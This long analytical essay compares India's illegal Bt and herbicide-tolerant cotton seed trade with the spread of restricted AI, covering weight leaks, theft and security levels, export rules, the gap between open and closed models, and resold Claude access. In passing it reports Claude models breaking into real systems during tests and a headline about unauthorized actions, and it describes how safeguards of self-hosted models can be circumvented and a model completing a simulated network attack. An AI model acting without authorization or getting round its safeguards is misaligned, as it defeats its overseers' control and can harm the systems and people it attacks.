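Prices give some support to the idea that only a limited number of producers could make the illegal seed. Bt seed costs no more to produce than ordinary hybrid seed, and the illegal producers had no research costs to recover. If any farmer could have made it, competition should have pushed the price down towards that of an ordinary hybrid, but illegal F1 seed cost nearly twice as much. Ramaswami and colleagues infer that its suppliers had market power, through control of the parent lines or through the trusted contacts needed to sell it. The high price could also have other causes, since sellers of illegal goods charge for the risk of arrest, and a sudden rush of demand can keep prices high for a few seasons even with many suppliers. But the risk of arrest in Gujarat was low, and the high price fits a limited number of producers better than it fits widespread production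 by farmers.

The F2 seed is a harder case for the researchers. It made up nearly half of the illegal area in their survey, and producing it doesn't require parent lines. Raiding every seed plot in the state would not have affected its supply for the first season. After that, though, farmers would have had no new F1 crop to take F2 seed from, and the later generations lose vigour. So a crackdown on producers would probably have worked slowly, over perhaps two or three years. The researchers also found that ownership of the parent lines was already "fairly dispersed" by the time of their fieldwork, so the best time to act had been 2001, when one company and its contractors still held most of them.

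Seed law gave the state adequate powers to raid, inspect and seize seed supplies, but it exempted exchanges between farmers. Dealers exploited the exemption by selling illegal seed loose, without a company seal or a bill, so that a sale looked like an exchange. The exemption also let the state government claim not to know how much illegal seed farmers were planting.

The government had reasons to hold back. The seed was popular, and the harm looked small because regulators had tested the same gene in Mahyco's hybrids and approved it. Inaction was easier still because India's central government decides which crops are safe while the states do the enforcing, so Gujarat would have had to take the blame for a rule it had not made. Ramaswami and colleagues suspect that the local seed industry was the deciding factor. They attended a meeting of seed producers whose representatives talked about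 their ties to politicians. The producers put up with occasional raids and arrests because they understood that the state could not openly back an illegal business. *Agricultural biotechnology in India* (2005), a contemporary paper on the same events, states more bluntly that "public policy chickens out" when mass violation brings good business results.

The neighbouring state of Maharashtra also grows a lot of cotton, but illegal Bt seed did not spread much there in the early 2000s. Ramaswami and colleagues note that Maharashtra was the home of MMB and produced no hybrid cotton seed, so its government had a reason to protect the company and faced no pressure from illegal producers. That supports the political explanation, but Maharashtra may also simply have had less illegal seed to begin with, because it had no seed growers.

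On balance, Gujarat was mostly unwilling rather than unable to enforce the law, at least against seed producers in the first few years. But no state is known to have made a determined effort at the time and succeeded, so the claim that Gujarat could have enforced it is an inference from how hybrid seed is made. Herring's official was probably right about the fields, because the state had no realistic way to police hundreds of thousands of farmers who liked the product. A government that waited until the seed reached farmers had given up the easier option of acting against producers.

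### How legal seed overtook illegal seed

Legal seed overtook illegal seed in 2006, and enforcement seems to have had little to do with it. At first, only three legal Bt cotton hybrids were available, and farmers told Ramaswami and colleagues that just one of them performed well. The committee began approving others in 2004. SeedQuest's *Decisions taken in the 65th Meeting of the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee* (2006) lists several that the committee approved for northern India at one meeting in April 2006. By then, more than 20 companies had licensed the gene from MMB to put into their own hybrids, which included some of the best in the country.

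The price also fell. In 2006 the government of Andhra Pradesh decided that MMB was abusing its monopoly and imposed a cap that halved what the company could charge. Other states followed. Halving the 1,600-rupee price gives 800 rupees, slightly below the 880 rupees that the median grower in the 2004 survey was willing to pay for legal seed. If growers elsewhere were willing to pay similar amounts, the caps lowered the price of legal Bt cotton from one that most farmers would refuse to one that about half would accept, even without counting the better hybrids.

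The two causes are hard to separate because they came so close together. The illegal share fell from 74% in 2003 to 61% in 2005, before any cap, and Ramaswami and colleagues credit the newly approved hybrids with lowering the price of illegal seed. But the share fell most steeply in the year of the caps. Either way, the illegal area shrank by 40% between 2005 and 2007, so legal growth alone does not explain the smaller share.

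Gujarat was the exception. In a survey of 200 growers there, illegal seed still covered 60% of the cotton area in 2007. The underground hybrids suited local conditions, farmers knew the sellers, and the producers were close by. Cheap legal seed of decent quality could compete with that trade but evidently could not eliminate it within two years.

The caps may also have helped create the next illegal market. Ramaswami and colleagues warned in 2011 that if governments would not protect the returns on a successful seed, companies might hold back newer ones. Farmers were already sowing herbicide-tolerant cotton in 2016, when Monsanto withdrew its application to sell it in India after a royalty dispute with the government, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why isn’t India’s government arresting farmers using unapproved herbicide-tolerant GMO cotton seeds?* (2018), which carries a Reuters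 report.

### Herbicide-tolerant cotton

No version of the herbicide-tolerant seed has ever been legal in India, where it is called HTBt cotton because it usually carries Bt genes too. In SciDev.Net's *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton* (2021), dealers said growers in Gujarat had been planting it commercially for more than a decade.

The best evidence on buyers comes from Ambika Subash, a doctoral student in economics. In May 2025 she surveyed more than 80 households in five villages of Dhar district, Madhya Pradesh, and she described the results in Down To Earth. All of the households knew the seed was probably illegal, and nearly half admitted to using it at least once in the previous five years. A packet cost 1,500 to 2,100 rupees, compared with 900 to 1,000 for the popular legal Bt brands.

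That is a price gap of 1.5 to 2.3, compared with 0.77 for illegal F1 seed in 2004. The Gujarat growers were buying a cheaper copy of something they could get legally. In Dhar, no legal seed offers the trait, so buyers pay extra for it. Informist's *USDA foreign service cuts India 2025-26 cotton output view* (2025) reports that the US Department of Agriculture's office in India puts the saving on hand weeding at 7,000 to 8,000 rupees an acre. Industry figures suggest farmers now sow nearly two packets an acre, so the illegal seed adds roughly 1,000 to 2,300 rupees an acre to their costs. Most of them would still be better off at a much higher price.

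The trade that Subash describes closely resembles the network that Ramaswami and colleagues found twenty years earlier, but with better marketing. Farmers heard about the seed from company agents and WhatsApp groups. One company paid for 15 farmers to visit a farm in Gujarat where its variety was growing. The packets carried brand names such as "Bahubali 4G" and "Killer", and a farmer admitted that the distributor named on one packet might not exist. Farmers said the packets came by mail order from Gujarat. In one village the seed arrived on buses, and local middlemen took it to farmers' houses or handed it over at isolated spots.

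Some of the larger growers who adopted the seed early have since gone back to legal Bt cotton or switched crops, because the "Killer" variety yielded less cotton by weight. The sample is small, and people may understate how often they break the law, so the survey can't show how common the seed is across the state.

National estimates come almost entirely from the seed industry. A member of the National Seed Association of India's governing council told SciDev.Net that illegal sales rose from 3 million packets in 2020 to 7.5 million in 2021. For 2025, the American office passed on a trade estimate of 15–25% of India's cotton area. The newest and highest estimate comes from a study that the South Asia Biotechnology Centre released in October 2026 with the support of two seed-industry associations. Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026) reports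 the study's estimate that farners grew the seed on 6.5 to 7.2 million acres in the 2025–26 season, or 24–30% of the country's cotton, and bought 12.5 million packets worth 15 billion rupees.

The associations have two reasons to prefer a large number. Their members are losing sales. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports that purchases of the main legal Bt seed fell by 22.3% between 2022 and 2026. The members also want the government to approve the herbicide-tolerant version so that they can sell it. C. D. Mayee, the president of the centre that did the study, also wants the seed made legal. In 2001 he was one of the two government scientists who tested Navbharat's cotton in the fields near Ahmedabad.

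Some of the study's arithmetic is generous. IANS's *India's cotton output moderates to 290.91 lakh bales in FY26* (2026) gives the official cotton area for the season as 11.48 million hectares. The study's acreage is 23–25% of that area, near the bottom of its stated range. Its figures also imply a price of 1,200 rupees a packet, only about a tenth more than legal seed, which is hard to reconcile with what farmers in Dhar were paying.

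The study surveyed farmers and tested plants in 16 districts of Maharashtra, Telangana, Andhra Pradesh and Rajasthan, and none in Gujarat or Madhya Pradesh. It found the illegal seed on 58% of farms or fields in Maharashtra and 66% in Telangana, though these figures presumably describe the sampled districts better than the whole states. Jha also treats the 98.2% of samples with at least one modified gene as illegal, but the approved Bt genes would also give a positive result on that test. Even allowing generously for these problems, the seed is plainly common, as both the 2021 and 2026 estimates indicate and as people's openness about growing it suggests.

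Maharashtra's part in this is striking, given how little illegal seed reached it in the early 2000s. Its lack of seed producers did not keep illegal seed out for long once Gujarat's producers had seed that Maharashtra's farmers badly wanted and could not buy legally.

### Raids that stop at the shop

Farmers have been defying the ban in public for years. The 2018 report describes a government reluctant to upset farmers, a large bloc of voters, before the next year's general election. Genetic Literacy Project's *Let the government arrest us* (2021) reports that farmers' groups were planning to plant more of the seed in protest. Farmers take fairly little risk in daring the government to arrest them, because it would have to jail a quarter or more of a state's cotton growers.

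The authorities do act against sellers. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Sale of Pesticides* (2019), given to parliament in July 2019, summarizes what the states had reported. Maharashtra had seized 9,387 packets and about a tonne of loose seed, and opened 20 police cases. Telangana had booked 40 cases and arrested 44 people. Gujarat, where much of the seed seems to come from, reported eight incidents in a year.

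Telangana comes closest to a real test of whether a willing state can stop the trade. Besides making arrests, it set up state and district committees and banned glyphosate on cropped land to reduce the reason for buying the seed. The share of its seed samples that tested positive fell from 22% in 2017 to 17% in 2018 and under 3% in 2019. The state credited its close monitoring, but inspectors did not choose the samples at random, and dealers who expect a test can move the illegal packets out of the shop and sell them by phone. If the 2026 study is even roughly right about Telangana, the success was either brief or smaller than it appeared.

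Maharashtra and Telangana together seized the equivalent of about 78,000 packets, while the industry estimated sales across India in 2020 at 3 million packets. This total assumes that Telangana seized 29,647 kilograms of seed, not 29,647 quintals as the ministry's reply states. At the value given in the reply, a packet would be worth about 14 rupees if the figure were in quintals and a more plausible price of nearly 1,400 rupees if it were in kilograms.

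Ramaswami and colleagues argue that seed production is the weak point in the illegal trade, but the authorities rarely trace the seed to where it is produced. The agriculture minister told parliament that no state had reported any production of unapproved seed, according to Krishak Jagat's *No state has reported the production of seed of unapproved Bt gene*. Yet millions of packets were produced, which takes fields of workers pollinating flowers by hand. A central committee investigated the illegal cotton and submitted its findings in May 2018, but as of 2021 the government had not published them. "No government is interested in knowing where these HTBt seeds are produced," Vijay Jawandhiya, a farmers' leader in Maharashtra, told SciDev.Net. The central regulator, asked about the trade, said that enforcement was the states' responsibility.

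A case from Telangana in July 2026 shows how an investigation can reach a producer and then stall. Officials inspected a trader in the town of Kagaznagar and seized seed worth 377,000 rupees, perhaps 250 packets. A state laboratory confirmed the herbicide-tolerance gene within days, and police opened a case against eight people, including the two managing directors of the well-known company that had supplied the seed. The technical work of tracing a packet from a shop to a manufacturer had taken six days, but police and agriculture officials then stopped talking about the case. Telangana Today's *Police, Agriculture officials draw flak for being silent* (2026) mentions hearsay about possible pressure from senior officials and politicians. Officials had also reportedly sent new samples for a second test.

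India's failure to enforce its ban still looks more like unwillingness than inability, though less clearly than in 2001. The state can identify producers when it tries. But illegal seed now accounts for perhaps a quarter of the country's cotton, farmers in several states would oppose a crackdown, and a government willing to start one might not sustain it through an election.

### An approval still pending

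The regulator has considered herbicide-tolerant cotton on and off since at least 2010, when it let Mahyco begin an advanced stage of field trials, as BioSpectrum reported at the time. Monsanto withdrew the application in 2016, and its new owner, Bayer, resubmitted it in 2021. In 2023 the committee asked Mahyco for a new dossier on how well the seed resists particular pests. AgbioInvestor's *India Approval of Bollgard II Roundup Ready Flex Cotton Delayed* (2023) projected that this would add at least two years. Mahyco applied again in 2024.

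Members of parliament asked in February 2025 why approval was taking so long. The government pointed to two Supreme Court cases from 2004 and 2005 about modified crops (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, *HTBT. Seeds*, 2025). That July the agriculture minister promised to take the matter up with the environment ministry (Das, *Govt to Discuss on Allowing Next-Generation Bt Cotton*, 2025). By December the American office thought the regulatory bottleneck was easing, but the seed companies were still asking for approval in October 2026. In mid-November farmers in Gujarat were asking for newer modified crops too (The Pioneer, *Gujarat farmers seek next generation of GM crops, urge science-led policy*, 2026).

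The experience of 2006 suggests that approval would shrink the illegal trade substantially, provided the legal seed is good and reasonably cheap. Approval would not legalize the illegal seed that farmers already have. Mahyco's version has two Bt genes and the herbicide-tolerance gene. Nearly 42% of the samples in the 2026 study had a fourth gene, an insect-resistance gene called Vip3A that India has never approved, so underground breeders already offer a trait that the legal product would lack.

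## How AI model weights get out

The argument's fourth premise is that restricted AI resembles the goods that leaked in the past, and model weights fit it best. Anyone who has the file can copy it as easily as PGP, and the copies work as well as the original, unlike seed saved from hybrid cotton. But most people who obtained a leading model's weights would have no computer that could run them, whereas farmers who obtained modified soybeans already had fields to plant them in.

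### What a holder can do with the file

A person with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer seeing the requests or being able to switch it off. They can also train it further on their own data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how often models refuse dangerous requests, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model did on those tests.

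The weights file does not include the training data, the developer's methods or the next model. A model stolen in January will work just as well in December, but it will be less valuable if the developer has released better ones by then.

Running the model takes a lot of memory because the computer has to keep all the weights close to its processors. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the size of each one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, that comes to 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to 1.4 terabytes but loses some accuracy.

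Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 4-bit version needs at least ten chips. They usually come in servers of eight, so the model would need two servers. Together these hold about 2.26 terabytes, which leaves about 0.86 terabytes for the working memory that conversations use. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would need three servers. Many large models use only part of their weights for each word, which reduces the computation required but not the memory.

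A server of this kind costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but renting is far cheaper. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $1,150 a day. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company, a government or a criminal group with some money could. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips.

Hobbyists may soon be able to get similar capability from a smaller model, without the restricted file. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of leading models within a year.

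### Leaks by people who had permission

Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The company gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan.

Within another week, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, where it takes up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A Stanford team then showed that anyone could train that version to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did little about the copies people already had. In July 2023, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially.

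Meta's decision to give a model away after the leak looks like Brazil's legalisation of soybeans that farmers were already growing. But Meta owned the model and had commercial reasons for the release, so the leak's influence on the decision is hard to judge.

LLaMA was very likely to leak because so many people received it. If each recipient independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% with ten recipients and about 63% with a thousand (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Careful vetting lowers the risk from each person, but adding more recipients can easily cancel out the benefit.

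Weights shared with a smaller group have also leaked. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model named "Miqu" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that it behaved much like the models of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model Mistral built on Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal, and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

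Neither leak involved a sale, so there is no gray-market price to compare with a legal one. A seller of smuggled refrigerant can charge every customer, but the first buyer of a weights file can give it to everyone else, which makes a leaker unlikely to earn a lasting income. People who leak weights seem to do it for other reasons, such as enthusiasm or a belief that models should be open, and controls that make the trade unprofitable would not deter them.

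There has been no publicly confirmed leak of a leading closed model's weights since 2024. Leading developers mostly sell access to their models rather than handing over the weights, though some let large cloud companies host them. Anthropic did accidentally publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026 because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a forum post from the next day, mentions that there were already a thousand copies on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its author believed that the weights had not leaked.

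In *numbat*, the anonymous Hugging Face account burner22 describes a 14-trillion-parameter model that it says was taken from an unfinished Anthropic training run. The claim is unverified. The file list includes only the first of 772 pieces, about 0.13% of the stated 7.72 terabytes, so nobody could run the model from it. The stated size is consistent with 14 trillion parameters at slightly more than 4 bits each, but a hoaxer could have calculated a matching size.

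### Theft and the five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, defines five security levels that much of the debate now uses. Each level describes a developer that could probably stop a certain kind of attacker. The attacker resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources |
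|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

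The budget grows a thousandfold between the third and fifth levels. RAND thought no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably take years and help from national security agencies. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at level two or three. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI companies, and that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months.

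Developers have made modest claims about their security. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it said the new standard should protect the weights from most criminals and corporate spies. It did not claim the standard would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, or the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its February 2025 safety framework. It recommended level two for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level four for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for future models and did not show what level Google had reached.

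One of Anthropic's measures is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, this gives security staff time to notice a transfer. At 10 megabytes a second, 1.4 terabytes would take about 39 hours, and at one megabyte a second, more than 16 days. PGP was small enough to fit on a floppy disk, so this kind of limit could not have protected it.

In 2026 Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes earlier incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards during tests, broke into real computer systems. The move followed these incidents, so it was not simply a response to the danger of theft.

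On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of the weights. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a long delay for a company competing with other AI developers, so Anthropic presumably thought its existing protection fell short of what the next model would need.

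### What the lack of known thefts is worth

No theft of a leading language model's weights is publicly known, but thieves have taken lesser models. In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and its image models soon appeared online for anyone to download. Hobbyists built many other models from them.

The lack of reported thefts of larger models is weak evidence that none has happened, especially if the thief is an intelligence agency, which would want to use a stolen model secretly. The victim may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company that does notice may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems that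 held the models.

The lack of any public report that a leading model has been stolen is more reassuring about criminals and activists than about states, because criminals and activists are more likely to publish what they steal or boast about it, as NovelAI's intruders did. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that the public would have learned of such a theft only 20% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 44%. If the public would learn of 90% of thefts by criminals and activists, hearing nothing should lower a 50% estimate for those groups to about 9%. The 50%, 20% and 90% figures are invented, but the lack of reports would still be more reassuring about criminals than about states under any plausible ones.

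The lack of public reports doesn't show that the security works, either. Perhaps few people have seriously tried to steal model weights. Researchers could estimate how much seed and refrigerant was getting past the authorities by surveying farmers or measuring the air. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies has a comparable way to count attempts to steal weights.

### The American rule on closed weights

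The US government briefly tried to control where developers could send their weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled exports. Sending them abroad would require a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

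The rule applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By that rule, a trillion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens would be just over the line. (For models that use only part of their weights for each word, only the part in use counts.)

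The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The department also did not want to control closed models weaker than the best open ones, since foreigners could already download something better. The rule therefore aimed to protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, and each strong open release would have reduced that lead.

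A developer could lawfully exempt its own model from the control by publishing it. This exemption resembles the treatment of PGP's source code, which the government let MIT Press export as a printed book.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, and told officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether an export control on weights would work. Even if enforced, it would have restrained law-abiding companies but not spies who steal weights.

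### How far open models trail closed ones

Deliberate release has given the public far more capability than any known leak has. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

CAISI estimates each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses data on which models solve which tasks to estimate model ability and task difficulty together. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has even odds (a 50% chance), the stronger one has odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

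CAISI used this method in spring 2026 and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading models. The gap looked smaller two months later. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber tasks.

Using its own index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from an estimate of about three in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* has the newest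 measurement, which covers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release.

| Measured by | Date | Models and abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | About 3 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
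| UK institute, in The Decoder | August 2026 | Best open-weight models, cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

Each group uses different tests and some rows cover a single model, so the rows don't form a trend. Together they suggest a lag of between three and eight months.

A single lag figure also averages results that vary widely between tests. On one set of school math competition problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6%, slightly above Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train models on it, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In its announcement, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

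Benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Benchmark comparisons also leave out anything developers have not yet released or shown to the testers.

A model that trails by half a year can still be capable enough to worry about. The American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network. Given initial access, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Park reports that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive cyber work, and Moonshot then released the weights.

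### Do open models make theft pointless?

In India, approved Bt cotton took most of the market from illegal seed once it was good and reasonably cheap. Open-weight models seem to be having a similar effect among ordinary AI users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

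Open models also serve people whom closed ones turn away. When an intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. Their safeguards blocked its requests because, as the company put it in a statement quoted in ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The open model gave a legitimate user with an urgent need a lawful alternative, which most owners of sick cats lacked before 2024, but an attacker could have switched to it too.

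The remaining demand for stolen weights should come from people who need a model ahead of the open ones. If open models trail by three to eight months and a thief needs two months to get a stolen model running, the theft gives an advantage of one to six months. That could be very valuable to an intelligence agency, or to a rival developer that could study the model to improve its own. These buyers resemble the Indian farmers who wanted herbicide tolerance, which no legal seed offered. They are also the attackers that developers' security is least able to stop.

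There is direct evidence of some continuing demand for the leading models. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Strong open models are free to download, so a company that distills the leading models on that scale must want something the open models lack.

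Some open models may depend on capabilities distilled from closed models, whereas legal cotton seed did not depend on illegal seed. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. But the committee wants tougher measures against Chinese developers, and outsiders can't easily measure how much distillation contributed. If the committee is right, blocking distillation would make open models fall further behind and make the weights of closed models more worth stealing.

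## Resold access to closed AI models

Most people who want a closed model just want it to answer their requests. They don't need its weights, and anyone with a working account can sell them access. Access is a consumable good, because every answer has to come from servers that the developer or a licensed cloud company runs. A reseller whose accounts stop working has nothing left to sell. The developer is roughly like a refrigerant maker that owns the only factory and can refuse any order, but it has a huge number of customers, and a reseller's requests can look much like anyone else's.

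### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, but many programmers there use it through "transfer stations", businesses that resell access. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the trade in detail in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

A transfer station runs a server outside China. The customer sends requests to the server and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The station forwards each request to Anthropic through an account it controls and returns the answer, so the customer needs no foreign phone number or bank card. Legitimate companies such as OpenRouter also pass requests between users and AI developers, but under agreements with the developers.

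The work is divided among businesses that mostly don't deal with each other directly. Suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, and others provide the phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents that registration requires. The stations pool these accounts, spread requests across them and replace the ones that Anthropic shuts down. Their customers include individual programmers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell on the shopping site Taobao. Closing one station leaves the suppliers and customers in place, and Qian writes that a new one can be running within hours.

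The stations break Chinese law as well as Anthropic's terms, since China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Small stations usually go unpunished, though Qian says the risk grows with the size of the business. Qian thinks the Chinese government has little interest in keeping its developers away from American models. The third premise, that the authorities cannot or will not stop the trade, therefore holds because Anthropic is trying to stop it without success and the Chinese government, which has police powers over the sellers, is hardly trying.

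Qian's footnotes and caveats show that some of the account is much better supported than the rest.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Stations sell openly, and community lists rank them by price and uptime | Public listings |
| Stations keep prices low in three main ways | Public discussions among developers |
| Users range from students and professors to tech workers and hobbyists | Informal conversations |
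| Agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person | Informal conversations and desk research |
| Some accounts come from stolen payment cards | Qian calls the share difficult to verify |
| Stations systematically save and sell customers' conversations | Developers' assertions, which Qian calls unverified |

### Why the price falls to a tenth

Stations usually charge one yuan for tokens that AI developers sell for a dollar, which is about 14% of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%. The price gap, meaning the stations' price divided by the official price, is therefore between 0.1 and 0.3, though people in China cannot lawfully pay the official price.

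Stations get some of their supply from Anthropic at a discount. They collect the free credit that new accounts receive, buy other people's unused allowances, and exploit discounts meant for companies or universities. They also divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers. A subscription costs far less than the same usage billed by the token, because Anthropic sets the flat price on the assumption that most subscribers won't use their full allowance. Accounts paid for with stolen cards cost the station almost nothing.

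A station can also cheat by sending a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and relabeling the answer, or by using more tokens than the task needs. Some of the extra tokens come from switching accounts rather than cheating. Anthropic charges less for text it has recently processed on the same account, and a station that keeps switching accounts loses that saving.

The last source of income is the conversations. Every request and answer passes through the station's server, and records of a programmer working through a real problem with Claude are good training material for another model. Qian argues that the lowest prices, 5% or 10% of the official rate, make sense only if stations sell these records. Several Chinese developers have reportedly said that stations resell access just to attract customers and make their profit from the records.

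The low price is weaker evidence than it seems that stations sell users' records. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and its full allowance would cost $2,000 by the token. A station that uses the whole allowance and charges a tenth of the official price takes in $200, so it breaks even without selling any records. If the allowance is worth more than $2,000, or the card is stolen, the station makes a profit. Qian does not give the real ratio between the allowance's value and the subscription price. Datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face with no clear source, which is some evidence of sales, but they could have come from somebody with an ordinary account. Qian later writes that users' data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

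### What the CISPA audit found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether resellers deliver the models they advertise. The team first looked for the addresses of unofficial resellers in code published with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a commercial language model, 21 used a reseller. The team then traced those addresses through other code and identified 17 resellers, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

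The researchers then tested three of the resellers between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 advertised services, and compared these with the official versions. None of the eight was a Claude model.

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but averaged only about 37% through resellers. The test covered just three resellers, and all three passed the identity test for this model, so the figures don't show model swapping across all 17 resellers, which is what Qian cites them as evidence for. The researchers suspect that the resellers were running the real Gemini with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. All three scored almost the same, so they may have shared a supplier, though the paper doesn't establish a cause.

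The identity test sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services (45.83%) failed. When the researchers tried the test on six services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest one 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain eleven failures.

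Only six of the eleven failures looked like the expected fraud, in which the customer gets a weaker model than the one ordered. In four others, the answers most resembled a newer or larger model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and one looked like a different version of the right model. Two of the six that looked weaker were services sold as GPT-5 whose answers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which a model that small could hardly do. The test picks the closest match from a list of known models, so these resellers may have been running a stronger model that was not on the list.

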